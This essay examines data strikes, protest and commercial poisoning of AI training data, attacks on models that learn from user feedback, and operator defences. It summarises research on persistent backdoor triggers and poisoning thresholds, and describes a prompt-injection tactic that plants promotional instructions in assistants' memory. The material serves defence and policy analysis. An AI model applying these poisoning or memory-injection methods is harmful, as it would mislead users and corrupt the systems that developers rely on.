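Honest people also report in groups. If someone posts a death threat against a journalist, her colleagues may all report it within the hour, and the pattern of reports will look much like an attack. A platform that discarded every sudden burst of reports would probably discard the most urgent ones. It would also add to the sense that reporting is futile, which many people already have. Writers and journalists interviewed for PEN America's *Shouting into the Void* used the title phrase to describe their attempts to report abuse.

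Coordination alone therefore doesn't show that a reporting campaign is abusive. In 2012, critics accused a conservative Facebook group called Truth4Time of organising its members to flag pro-gay pages, while one of its administrators said the group had formed because gay-rights activists were flagging its members' posts. Counting reports or finding links between the accounts wouldn't show which reports were justified. Meta's definition sensibly requires that the campaign aim to get something taken down incorrectly, so someone has to look at the reported content before judging the campaign abusive.

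When an honest group reports an item to get it removed, judging the item only once does the group little harm, since one correct decision is enough. The main drawback is delay, which can matter a great deal if the post contains a threat or somebody's address. Platforms can reduce the delay by reviewing the most dangerous categories first, as YouTube did with reports of sexual content involving children.

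Wrongly rejecting an honest group's reports does more harm when those reports are also used as labels. Suppose 200 members of a small religious community report a new insult that outsiders don't recognise. The reviewers see nothing wrong and reject the reports, so the classifier learns that the insult is acceptable. All 200 people also get a worse record as reporters, and the platform gives their later reports less weight. A trusted flagger who knows the community could help, but many groups have no organisation that could apply for that status. Before giving anyone's reports less weight, an operator should have a second reviewer who knows the language and the community check some of the rejected reports.

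## Judging data strikes and poisoning as protest

Some groups coordinate, often openly, to put pressure on the company that runs a system. *Why Facebook users' "strikes" don't work (and how can we fix them)?* (2018) recounts how users of the Spanish social network Tuenti went on strike over its terms of service in 2009, and how Reddit users disrupted the site in 2015 in support of an employee who they thought had lost her job unfairly. Groups can also target the models that a company trains on its users' data. The operator then has to work out how much the group can change the model and whether the group's complaint is fair.

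### Three ways to gain leverage

Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Data Leverage*, use that term for the power people have over a company because its technology depends on their data. They describe three "data levers":

- In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data. They might stop writing reviews, block tracking software or leave altogether.
- In data poisoning, people supply data meant to make the system work badly. Uber and Lyft drivers have given false information about when they were available, and a browser tool called AdNauseam clicks on every advert so that the clicks reveal nothing about the user.
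- In conscious data contribution, people give their data to a competitor whose conduct they prefer.

Conscious data contribution doesn't damage anyone's model. Vincent and Hecht (2020) point out that many firms can use the same data, so people can help a rival while still using the original service. A small group can also make a large difference to a new company, because a model gains most from its first data. Vincent and colleagues cite an estimate that data from about 20% of a system's users could bring a competitor to around 80% of the best possible performance. But the competitor may still fail if it lacks money or if customers find it hard to switch.

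Poisoning lets a few people have a large effect, but it takes more effort than a data strike and can fail completely. If the company finds and deletes the poisoned data, the group has achieved only what a strike would have.

### Simulated strikes on a film recommender

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes using MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They used two datasets, one with a million ratings by 6,040 people and the other with 20 million ratings. They trained a standard recommender on all the ratings, then retrained it without the data of a randomly chosen group of people. They repeated this with up to 250 groups for each strike size.

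Their measure, "surfaced hits", is a total across all users. If a user gave at least four stars to ten of the films in the test data, the researchers counted how many of those ten were in the recommender's top ten predictions among that user's test films. Strikers could still use the service, but it ranked films for them by average rating because it had no data on their tastes.

With everyone's data, the recommender surfaced 77.4% of hits in the smaller dataset. A strike by 30% of users reduced this to 76.7%. Ranking films by average rating already surfaced about 76%, so the strike removed about half of what personalisation had added. A strike by 37.5% of users reduced the recommender's performance to that of a method from 1999. Small differences in performance can be worth a lot of money. Netflix has attributed about $1 billion in revenue to personalisation.

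The same percentage of strikers did less harm to the larger system:

| Strike by 30% of users | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikers | about 1,800 | about 41,400 |
| Benefit of personalisation lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit of personalisation lost, non-strikers only | 25.4% | 4.2% |

In the larger dataset, most of the loss fell on the strikers. Other users were hardly affected because the remaining ratings contained much the same information about people's tastes. A strike would have needed 77% of users to hurt the others as much as a 30% strike did in the smaller dataset.

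Such diminishing returns also limit strikes against language models. Suppose a model's error rate is proportional to *n*^(−0.1), where *n* is the number of training examples and the exponent is invented for illustration. Losing 1% of the data then raises the error rate by about 0.1%, so a developer with plenty of data can ignore a small strike. Losing 30% raises it by about 3.6%, and losing half by about 7%.

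Strikers against a chatbot are at a further disadvantage because someone who opts out of training usually gets the same model as everyone else, so the company doesn't lose the benefit of personalising that person's answers. The strike can only hurt the company by reducing its training data, and in the larger film dataset this effect was small.

A boycott, in which people also stop using the service, did far more damage. A 30% boycott reduced surfaced hits from 77.4% to 53.9%. Losing 30% of the users would by itself have reduced the figure to about 54%, so nearly all of the damage came from lost users rather than worse recommendations.

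Strikes by people with similar tastes most affected others like them. When half of the women struck, surfaced hits fell by 0.38% for the remaining women and 0.09% for men. When half of the horror fans struck, the drop was about seven times as large for the other horror fans as for everyone else. Some of these differences may be noise, because they are small and a strike by artists slightly improved the recommendations for other artists.

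A strike can also change what a model learns by changing who is left to rate it. Suppose 40% of the people who rate a chatbot dislike flattery, and half of them stop rating in protest. The remaining critics make up 25% of raters, and training will probably push the model further towards flattery, even though nobody poisoned the data. A strike by honest users also raises an attacker's share of the ratings. In the earlier example of 1,000 ratings from a group and 10,000 from honest users, the group's share would rise from 9% to 12.5% if 30% of the honest ratings disappeared.

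### How small a coordinated group can be

A group that coordinates changes to its data may need far fewer members than a data strike. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies a group that wants a classifier to connect a chosen signal with a chosen label. For example, freelancers might put an unusual character in their résumés so that a job site's classifier learns to tag any résumé containing it as "software developer". Whatever one thinks of the cause, this is poisoning by the definition used here, because the job site doesn't want its classifier to do that.

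Hardt and colleagues proved a lower bound on the group's success. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate it in this form:

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ × ((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)

- S is the chance that the classifier gives the target label to an ordinary person's data once someone has added the signal to it.
- α is the group's share of the training examples, so it is the poisoned share.
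- ξ is the fraction of honest examples that already contain the signal.
- Δ is the largest lead that any other label has over the target label among honest examples with the signal. If 92% of honest résumés with a certain text have another label and 2% have the target label, the lead is 0.9.
- ε measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one. It is 0 if the classifier makes the best prediction for its training data. Otherwise, the classifier is the best one for some other data distribution, and ε is the most by which the two distributions can disagree about the probability of any event.

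Older copies of the paper give a different formula, because Hardt and colleagues corrected how the result depends on ε in 2024.

The bound is easier to understand when ε is 0. For each input, the best classifier chooses the label with the most support in the training data. The group therefore fails only where honest examples with the signal outvote its own, and the formula becomes:

S ≥ 1 − Δ × (honest examples with the signal) / (the group's examples)

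Suppose the group supplies 125 of 25,000 résumés (0.5%), and one honest résumé in a thousand, or about 25 in total, happens to contain the signal. If Δ is 0.9, the group succeeds at least 1 − 0.9 × 25/125 = 82% of the time. If one honest résumé in a hundred contains the signal, there are about 249 of them and the bound falls below zero, so the theory no longer guarantees any success, although the group might still succeed.

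In this version, the group has to outnumber only the honest examples that contain its signal, regardless of the dataset's total size. The same reasoning explains why five pupils could determine what SimSimi told people about one girl. However, the formula assumes a classifier that learns perfectly from its data. Under that assumption, a single poisoned example would succeed completely if no honest example contained the signal, but a real model is unlikely to behave that way.

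Sometimes members can change their text but not its label. Hardt and colleagues show that the group's success then also depends on *p*, the smallest chance that honest data gives an input the target label. When ε is 0, the bound is S ≥ 1 − ξ(1 − *p*)/(*p*α). If *p* is 10%, the signal in the example must be ten times rarer among honest résumés to give the same 82% guarantee.

### The résumé experiment

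Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a site for freelancers. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model that classifies text, to tag each résumé with up to ten IT skills. Their signal was a rare dash, which they inserted after every 20 words in the group's résumés. They then inserted it into all the test résumés and counted how often the model predicted the target skill. They trained the model more than 2,000 times.

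When the group could change both the text and the label, it consistently succeeded with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When it could change only the text, it needed to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill. That came to about 1% of all résumés when the target skill was database administrator and 5% when it was software developer, which was much more common. Even then, the model often listed the target skill without ranking it first.

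Longer training made the group more powerful, presumably because the model learned the planted connection more thoroughly. The spacing of the dashes had little effect.

These results may not apply to a chatbot. The closest equivalent is a reward model, such as the one Meta trained to predict hearts. The bound doesn't cover a model that writes answers, and in the experiment only résumés containing the dash were supposed to get a different result. The job site could also block the trick by converting unusual characters to ordinary ones before training. A group that uses a common phrase is harder to stop this way, but it has to outnumber the honest people who use the phrase.

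### Mistakes, rival groups and developers who respond

The bound also assumes that every member follows the instructions. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with members who used the wrong character or put it in the wrong place. In some cases, enough mistakes reduced the success rate from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data and 10% of its members making mistakes did better than one with 0.5% of the data and 40% making mistakes. The larger group still had more members who followed the instructions correctly (0.3% of the data against 0.225%), so some mistakes probably do harm rather than simply having no effect.

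Karan and colleagues' extended bound suggests why. It subtracts an extra amount when other people's altered examples, including a rival group's, contain the group's signal but favour a different label. Two equally large groups that attach opposite labels to the same signal can cancel each other's guarantee, while groups with unrelated signals needn't interfere. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) also allows for many groups with overlapping aims, and *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) notes that a user's history with a system may matter as well as group size. An operator who sees two campaigns therefore can't assume that they will balance out.

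Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, conclude that nobody can predict a group's success without also considering how the developer trains the model. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) looks at developers who use differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the trained model. In principle, this should force a group to recruit more members, but it can't stop a large enough group, because the influence of many people still adds up.

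Recruiting members is itself difficult. Hardt and colleagues suppose that taking part places a burden *c* on each person, and that people who stay out still get a fraction γ of the benefit. A self-interested person then joins only if the group's success rate S is greater than *c*/(1 − γ). If *c* is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, the group must already succeed more than 40% of the time before joining is worthwhile. Once it passes that point, it can keep growing without further persuasion. People who join out of anger or principle may not make this calculation, and they are probably the most likely to start a protest.

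### Poison Fountain and r/poison

The best-known current campaigns try to poison web pages rather than ratings or chats. Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026, asks website owners to link to pages of false or harmful information, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026). The aim is for AI companies' crawlers, which collect web pages, to follow the links and bring the material into training data. The campaign's site presents AI as a threat and the links as a way to fight back.

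It is unclear who runs the project. *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, a summary of a report by The Register, says The Register's source works for a major US technology company and asked to remain anonymous. So the claim that industry insiders run the project rests largely on their own word.

Souly and colleagues' study of hidden triggers inspired the project, but it supports the project less than the organisers seem to think. Even if 250 documents can plant one rare trigger, it doesn't follow that a few hundred pages of assorted errors would make a model worse at everything, especially when accurate pages on the same subjects vastly outnumber them.

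Reddit's r/poison is a forum about data poisoning and AI scraping. It started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026). The number of people posting false information may be much smaller, since followers don't have to post. In the forum's best-known success, members' posts led the search engine DuckDuckGo to show an AI summary with the claim that President Trump had died of rabies. In one of those posts, the member also wrote that the vice president had died aged 205, which a person would have recognised as a joke.

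Gray writes that DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed" the claim, which has since disappeared from the summary. It is much more likely that the model took the claim from posts in its search results, as with the hot-dog page that Schneier on Security discussed. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research in which 13 words on a site like Reddit were often enough to change the answer of an AI agent that retrieved them.

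Companies also do this for profit. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a biohacking forum complain that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments spam it, hoping chatbots will pick up their posts. Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that poison groups and brands are doing much the same thing under different names.

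| Campaign | What it targets | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | Web scraping for training | None measured |
| r/poison | Scraping of Reddit posts | A false search summary, since corrected |
| Peptide and hormone sellers | Scraping and AI search | Spam on a forum |
| AdNauseam | Advert clicks, an implicit signal | Clicks that reveal less about the user |

There is no good public evidence that any of these campaigns changed the weights of a commercial model. To show that one did, someone would have to find that the model repeats the false claim with search switched off, and that versions trained before the campaign do not. Even then, the claim might have come from another source.

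Companies also clean their data before training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says this makes a commercial chatbot considerably harder to poison than people might expect. It adds that models for hospitals or banks may be easier targets because they often learn from narrower data with fewer checks. Reddit told Gray that its improved systems block 23 million views of spam a day, but that figure covers all spam, so it doesn't show how well Reddit handles r/poison.

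None of these campaigns is known to have organised votes on a chatbot's answers. That could change, since voting takes less effort than running a website and may affect a model much sooner.

### Arguments for protest poisoning

Supporters' most persuasive argument is about consent. Companies have trained models on people's writing and pictures without asking them, and many chatbot companies train on conversations unless the user finds the setting and turns it off. Some artists use Nightshade, a tool that makes small changes to their pictures to confuse AI models trained on them. An artist who alters her own pictures before posting them isn't obviously doing anything wrong, even if a company that takes them without permission ends up with a worse model.

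The complaint about consent is weaker when someone poisons a chatbot by voting, because that person has chosen to use the service and can usually keep their chats out of training by opting out and not voting. The complaint supports withholding data much better than it supports voting dishonestly.

Supporters also argue that ordinary people have little other leverage. One person's departure makes almost no difference to a company with hundreds of millions of users, and courts and lawmakers are slow. In 2018, protesters wanted Facebook to submit to monthly legal audits and let an independent organisation investigate its data breaches. Those demands were reasonable, and users had no obvious way to force Facebook to meet them. But users can leave in large groups, support a competitor, complain to a regulator or sue. Poisoning is harder to justify if a campaign hasn't tried any of these.

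Nick Vincent told Quartz, in *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*, that every customer of a tech company is "in a sense an employee" because customers generate the data. If that is right, withholding data in a data strike is like withholding labour, and many countries protect the right to strike by law. Poisoning is closer to sabotaging a factory's goods, which even people who support strikes often oppose.

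A strike also ends when the two sides agree, but poisoning doesn't. Vincent and colleagues suggest that a group could poison some data and offer the "antidote" in return for concessions. This works if the company hasn't trained on the data yet and the group can list the poisoned examples. After training, the company would probably have to go back to an older version of the model or retrain it, so the group may have nothing useful to offer.

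### Arguments against it

The main objection is that much of the harm falls on people who have no part in the dispute, such as patients who get bad medical advice from a poisoned model. AIhub describes research in which replacing 0.001% of a training dataset's tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to spread harmful errors. Vincent and colleagues give similar warnings about systems that block hate speech or help disabled people. They also think vandalising shared resources such as Wikipedia would very likely do more harm than good, because it hurts readers everywhere and many organisations besides the intended target.

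One reply is that the developer is responsible because it chose to train on material it hadn't checked. The developer does deserve some of the blame, but this doesn't excuse the person who wrote the false medical advice, who could foresee the same harm. Some supporters also compare Poison Fountain to copy protection, since companies that pay would get good data and those that scrape would get poison. That defence would be better if the poison could reach only companies that ignored a site's refusal to be scraped, but search engines, archives and researchers collect web pages too.

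Poisoners are also hard to hold to account. Nobody outside Poison Fountain knows who decides what it publishes or when it would stop, whereas a union can publish its demands, hold a vote and call off a strike. Website owners who link to Poison Fountain may not have checked its pages. Supporters can fairly reply that people who criticise their employers need anonymity, but anonymous organisers could still publish demands and avoid dangerous subjects such as medicine.

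The same methods work for causes the organisers would hate. Vincent and colleagues note that hate groups already exploit search terms with few good results to spread their material. Anyone who builds a convenient tool for poisoning models has to expect such groups to use it.

The law on poisoning is unsettled. Vincent and colleagues say it may fall under laws on fraud or computer misuse, including the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depending on the country and the details. Dishonest ratings may also breach a service's terms even where they are legal, and the company could then close the account. Data strikes carry much less risk. People can stop using a service, and privacy laws in the European Union and California let them ask for their data to be deleted.

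Data strikes and conscious data contribution seem easy to defend, and so does altering one's own work to make it less useful to scrapers. Planting false information that strangers may rely on is much harder to justify, even in a good cause. Some cases fall in between, such as delivery drivers giving misleading data to a system that sets their pay. This may mainly hurt the company, or it may delay somebody's medicine.

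### What the operator can do

The operator can decide what to train on without settling these arguments, because a poisoned rating has the same effect on the weights whether a protester or a fraudster sent it. Motive matters more when the operator decides whether to ban someone, call a lawyer or change a policy.

**Operators should offer a proper opt-out.** People who can easily withhold their data have less reason to corrupt it. The setting should cover votes and reports as well as ordinary chats, or the operator should at least say clearly that it doesn't. Because of diminishing returns, losing this data usually does little harm to a large service. The operator should still check which groups are opting out, since the users who still contribute data may want different things. Vincent, Hecht and Sen worry that companies could use simulated strikes to find out whose data they can do without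 and then ignore those people's interests. If a small language community opted out, the average score might barely change while its members got much worse answers.

Deletion is harder to carry out once a model has learned from the data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. Operators who promise deletion should therefore say whether it affects existing models, future ones or both.

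Negotiation makes sense with a group that has named representatives and clear demands, because such a group can make an agreement and keep it. Some demands may be easy to meet, such as an opt-out that covers votes. Paying anonymous poisoners is a bad idea, because the operator can't tell whether they have stopped and others may copy them. But an operator shouldn't refuse to fix a real fault merely because the people who pointed it out behaved badly.

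**The operator can exclude data from known campaigns.** If a group announces that its members will rate dishonestly, leaving their ratings out of training turns the poisoning into a data strike. With the invented learning curve above, dropping 1% of the data would raise the error rate by only 0.1%. The danger is excluding too many people. If 500 couriers poison their ratings and the operator excludes all 20,000 couriers, the model loses most of what it could learn about their work, including their honest complaints. The operator can also exclude people's data without closing their accounts.

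**The operator should filter out what remains.** It has to identify members of an undeclared campaign from what they submit, and they can change their methods once it starts to catch them. A filter may also reject sincere criticism that is not part of the campaign. Staff should therefore read a sample of the rejected data, both to check the filter and because the complaints in it may be justified.

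## Choosing how often to update and whom an update reaches

Whatever filters the operator adds later, two design choices affect how much harm poisoned feedback can do: how long to wait between updates, and whether an update goes to one user, one organisation or everyone. Both involve trade-offs, and waiting longer between updates protects less than it seems to.

### Attacks on models that learn as data arrive

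In online learning, the extreme case of frequent updating, a model changes a little after every example. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied attacks on simple classifiers that learn this way. After example *t*, the classifier changes its weights *w* by this rule:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × (slope of the loss on example *t* + slope of a penalty on large weights)

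The step size η can change over time. The attacker knows every example and its order in advance, as well as the training method and any defences. They can alter up to *K* examples, within a permitted range. Real users know far less, so the results are close to a worst case.

The best examples for an attacker to alter depend on which versions of the classifier people use. If people use only the final version, and the step size η is constant or shrinks slowly, the attacker does best by altering examples near the end, because little honest data follows to undo the damage. If people use every version along the way, early changes usually do more harm because they affect more versions. If η shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, the attacker concentrates on the start in both cases, because the first step in a stream of 400 examples is 400 times as large as the last. This schedule was the most vulnerable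 of the three that Wang and Chaudhuri tested.

A developer who trains in rounds can shuffle each round's data so that users can't control where in the round their votes fall, but users can still choose which round to vote in. If a company plans to leave a version in place for a year, the votes cast just before that version's release are the most valuable to an attacker.

Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging the weights from the latter half of training, so that no version depends heavily on a few examples. They did not test this defence.

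An attacker can do well without knowing future data. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) gave the attacker only the learning rule, the current model and the data so far. The attacker can alter each example as it arrives, under an objective that penalizes the size of each change and every step at which the model is far from the attacker's target. The attacker plans many steps ahead, makes one change, and then plans again.

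On a simple clustering task with 500 steps, this attacker's total score was 1,265 (lower is better), against 1,256 for one who knew all the future data. Not attacking scored 3,643, and an attacker who considered only the current step did little better, at 3,372. The successful attackers made large changes early to move the model towards the target, then small ones to keep it there. An operator who looks only for sudden bursts of feedback would miss this second phase. However, these attackers could alter every example the model learned from, which no ordinary user could do.

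Attackers can also prepare a model gradually for a later attack. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) describes a series of updates that make a model unusually sensitive to one later batch of data, so that a single update on that batch damages the model. Monitoring the live system would detect this too late to prevent the damage, but testing each version before release could still catch it.

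In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) studied four standard defences and found conditions under which each resists rapid poisoning and others under which it fails. Against a weaker, more realistic attacker, the outcome depended on how easy the learning problem was, so an operator can't assume that a defence that worked on one task will work on another.

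### Whether waiting dilutes the poison

A monthly round contains far more honest data than a five-hour one, so it should dilute a burst of poisoned votes, but this may not help much if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and when the data was in random order, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. If the same holds for votes, 200 poisoned votes would have roughly the same effect in a monthly round as in a five-hour one, except on subjects where honest users vote the other way.

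Recent theory on preference learning separates a one-off attack from a sustained one. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider a system that learns from one comparison at a time, *K* in total, of which an attacker flips up to *C*. They measure regret, the total amount by which the system's choices fall short of the best possible ones. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, their method keeps regret below:

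(*d*/κ) × √(*K*/α) + *dC*/(κα)

Here *d* is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ depends on how people's choices reflect differences in reward. The method concentrates on the worst fraction α of outcomes.

The first part is the normal loss from learning, and the second is the loss added by the flipped labels. If the attacker flips 200 labels and stops, the added loss per comparison shrinks as honest data arrives, but if the attacker keeps flipping 1% of labels, it never shrinks because *C* grows along with *K*. For a cautious system that considers only the worst 10% of outcomes, the second part is 10 times as large and the first only about 3 times, so the guarantee against poisoning is weaker. The bound assumes a much simpler reward than a language model learns from, so it's a guide to how the damage grows rather than to its size.

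Waiting also has a drawback. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from an older version of the model makes a developer more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The main advantage of waiting is that staff have time to read the data and investigate suspicious accounts, so an operator who waits a month and then trains on everything unread gains very little.

Frequent releases also give attackers more chances to poison the feedback, because users of a live product can keep writing new prompts and voting on each new version's answers. By contrast, an attacker who can only flip labels in a fixed dataset cannot generate new comparisons, as *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes.

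### How one round's model shapes the next round's data

Users can rate only what the current version writes. Suppose a poisoned round raises the chance of a false answer from 1% to 5%. The attackers now see that answer five times as often. The average push is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), by the earlier formula, so each prompt moves the model almost five times as far. This makes the second round easier for them than the first. Honest users also see the false answer more often, but they will object only if they recognise it as false.

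Some unwanted behaviours reduce the feedback that would correct them. When Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, users had fewer edits to reject. A chatbot that learned to end conversations early would probably receive fewer complaints.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, analyse a loop in which users choose among a model's outputs and the next version learns to imitate their choices. If a fraction φ of users are malicious and everyone has many outputs to choose from, the chance of an output *x* in the next version is:

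new *p*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × [(1 − φ) × *h*(*x*)/(average *h*) + φ × *m*(*x*)/(average *m*)]

*h*(*x*) measures how strongly honest users favour the output, and *m*(*x*) measures the same for malicious users. The averages are over all of the current model's outputs.

For example, suppose 1% of a model's answers promote a certain brand and 10% of users are malicious. Honest users are half as likely to choose a promotional answer as an ordinary one, while malicious users are 20 times as likely. With these invented figures, the share of promotional answers rises to 2.1% after one round and 4.0% after two, and eventually levels off at about 15%. Honest users choose against promotional answers throughout, but at first they rarely see any.

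Wei and Zhang prove that the model still moves towards what honest users want if attackers' tastes are positively correlated with theirs. There is no such guarantee if the tastes conflict. But the result concerns overall satisfaction, so an attacker who agrees with honest users about everything except one brand could succeed while overall satisfaction continued to rise.

One experiment used a model that generates small pictures in ten classes. Simulated users liked aeroplanes best, and each round the model produced 50,000 pictures and trained on a selected 25,000 of them. With honest preferences, the model produced more and more aeroplanes. When an attacker flipped a carefully chosen 20% of the preference labels, the model drifted towards the least popular classes, although the pictures still looked fine. Flipping the same share at random had a weaker and more erratic effect.

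Mixing in real photographs pulled the model back towards the mixture of classes in those photographs, not towards what users wanted. For a chatbot, adding old, trusted text might similarly limit the drift without restoring what honest users had taught it. But these experiments did not involve training a language model, and 20% is a large share for an attacker to control.

### A toy model of repeated updates

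A simple model makes it easier to compare update schedules. Let *b* be the share of answers on some subject that contain an unwanted behaviour. Each round changes it by:

change in *b* = η(*a* − *cb*)

- *a* is the pressure from attackers, here 0.02.
- *c* is how strongly honest users correct the behaviour when they see it, here 0.1.
- η is how far one round moves the model, here 0.5.

All three values are invented. If *b* starts at 0 and the developer always trains from the last version, after *n* rounds *b* = 0.2 × (1 − 0.95^*n*). As *n* grows, *b* approaches 0.2, where honest correction balances the attack. If the developer instead starts from a clean base every time and uses only one round's data, *b* is always 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01.

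| Rounds | *b*, training onward | *b*, clean base each time | Time at five-hour updates | Time at weekly updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5 hours | 1 week |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 day | 5 weeks |
| 14 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 3 days | 14 weeks |
| 30 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 6 days | 30 weeks |
| 60 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 13 days | 60 weeks |

The behaviour takes about 14 rounds to complete half its rise, which is roughly three days if the model is updated every five hours and 14 weeks if it is updated weekly. If the attackers then stop, continued training takes another 14 rounds to halve the behaviour.

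The result depends heavily on whether honest users notice. If *c* is 0.02 instead of 0.1, as it might be for insecure code that runs without errors, *b* approaches 1. Getting halfway there takes about 69 rounds, or about two weeks with an update every five hours.

The table probably understates the risk of weekly updates, because it assumes that a round moves the model equally far whether the round contains five hours' data or a week's. A week yields about 34 times as much data as five hours. If η grew in proportion, *b* would reach 0.34 after the first weekly round, well above the level where it settles under five-hour updates. Honest users can't object to a behaviour until they see it in a release, so a large round can overshoot before any correction arrives. A developer who wants the benefit of infrequent updates therefore also has to limit how far each one moves the model.

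The model also leaves out release tests, filters, chance and attackers who change their methods. It holds the attackers' pressure constant, although they usually have more examples to upvote once the behaviour becomes common. It treats the subject in isolation, although training on one subject can change answers on others.

### Starting again from a clean base

The toy model assumes that honest feedback gradually removes poison once the attack stops. Evidence for this from experiments on planted triggers is mixed. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) trained three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, to refuse to answer whenever a hidden trigger appeared, then trained them further on clean data.

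Simple triggers made of rare word fragments mostly faded. After one stage of clean training on the same task, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 70% in the smallest model, from 87% to 4% in another, and from 46% to zero in the third. The researchers also optimised triggers to survive later training, choosing them so that training on the ordinary task would push the weights in a similar direction to training on the attack. These triggers still worked at least 99% of the time, even after further training on maths and programming.

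Developers often mix old examples into new training data so that a model doesn't forget earlier skills. In one model, the optimised trigger's success rate fell to 67% after later maths and programming training without old examples, but stayed at 100% when old examples were included. Those examples were clean, so removing poison from them would not have prevented this.

The attacker needed access to the model's internals to optimise the trigger, and also wrote the training responses. An ordinary user can do neither, so the effect of poisoned votes may well fade more like that of the simple triggers. But *Thought-Transfer* (2026) found that an attack on the reasoning of a 14-billion-weight model survived three further passes of training on clean data. The next few months of honest feedback may therefore not be enough to clean up a poisoned model.

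Restarting from a clean base removes the poison without anyone having to find it, as long as the new training data doesn't contain it. In the toy model, retraining the clean base on all 14 rounds' data brings *b* back to 0.10. The base must also predate the attack. If the developer makes last month's version the new base and it was already poisoned, every later restart will include the poison.

But restarting with only the latest data also discards what honest users taught the model in earlier rounds. A reasonable compromise is to keep a base model that has never learned from unreviewed feedback, and to add older feedback to each restart only after staff have checked it. This takes more computing and staff time than continuing to train the current model, so it suits a monthly cycle better than a five-hour one.

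### Limiting who receives an update

A smaller audience limits the damage from a successful attack, but it may also make the attack easier.

| What learns | Who a poisoned change reaches | Who can supply it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Everyone | Any user whose feedback the developer uses | Retrain or replace the model |
| One organisation's weights | That organisation | Its staff, and perhaps its customers | Retrain or replace its model |
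| Shared weights, through federated learning | Everyone who gets the shared model | Any participating device | Retrain or replace the model |
| One user's memory | That user | The user, and anyone whose links or documents they open | Delete the entry |

If 50 employees rate answers equally often, each supplies 2% of the ratings used to train their organisation's separate model. In a shared model with a million such raters, each would supply 0.0001%. A malicious employee therefore has far more influence over the separate model if the effect of poisoning depends mainly on the share of ratings that are poisoned. If it depends mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, the employee can affect either model about equally, but only their colleagues see the result in the separate one.

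Separate models are therefore a good defence against somebody who wants to influence the general public, but a worse one against a rival who wants to mislead one law firm and controls one employee's account. The operator can, however, compare the models and easily spot a product that only one firm's model recommends. Later training the shared model on every organisation's data would remove much of this protection.

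In federated learning, each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the change in weights to a central server. The server averages the changes from many devices and sends out a new shared model. This keeps conversations private, but it also prevents staff from checking them for poison. A person who controls a device can invent a change without training on any data, which is an exception to the rule that users can only supply data. If the server averages 1,000 changes, a device that multiplies its own by 1,000 has as much influence as all the others together. The server can prevent this by limiting the size of each change.

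Attacks on federated learning can seem more alarming in theory than they would be in a real product. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) evaluates them for production systems and challenges unrealistic assumptions about the attacker. An obvious assumption to check is the share of devices the attacker controls. Suppose a service has 10 million devices and picks 1,000 at random for each round. An attacker with 10,000 devices would average only one per round, and would need about 2 million to supply 20% of the changes.

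### Recommendations planted in personal memory

Many assistants store facts and instructions about a user and consult them in later conversations. Like the stored rules in Snowflake's demonstration, these entries don't change the model's weights, and a false one affects only the user whose memory contains it. But an outsider who can't influence the shared model may be able to influence many users' memories one at a time.

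Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found that 31 companies had used 50 different prompts to try to plant promotional instructions in assistants' memories (Microsoft, 2026). The companies were real businesses rather than criminal groups. They worked in fields including finance, health and law, and one sold security products.

The usual method was a button offering to summarise a web page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prompt filled in. The prompt contained a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant followed that instruction, it might favour the company weeks later, when the user had forgotten the button. Free tools for adding such buttons to a website were already available.

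Microsoft doesn't report how many of these attempts changed an assistant's recommendations. Success varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours. The finding is good evidence that ordinary companies want this kind of influence and will use an easy way to get it, but much weaker evidence about how many users they have misled.

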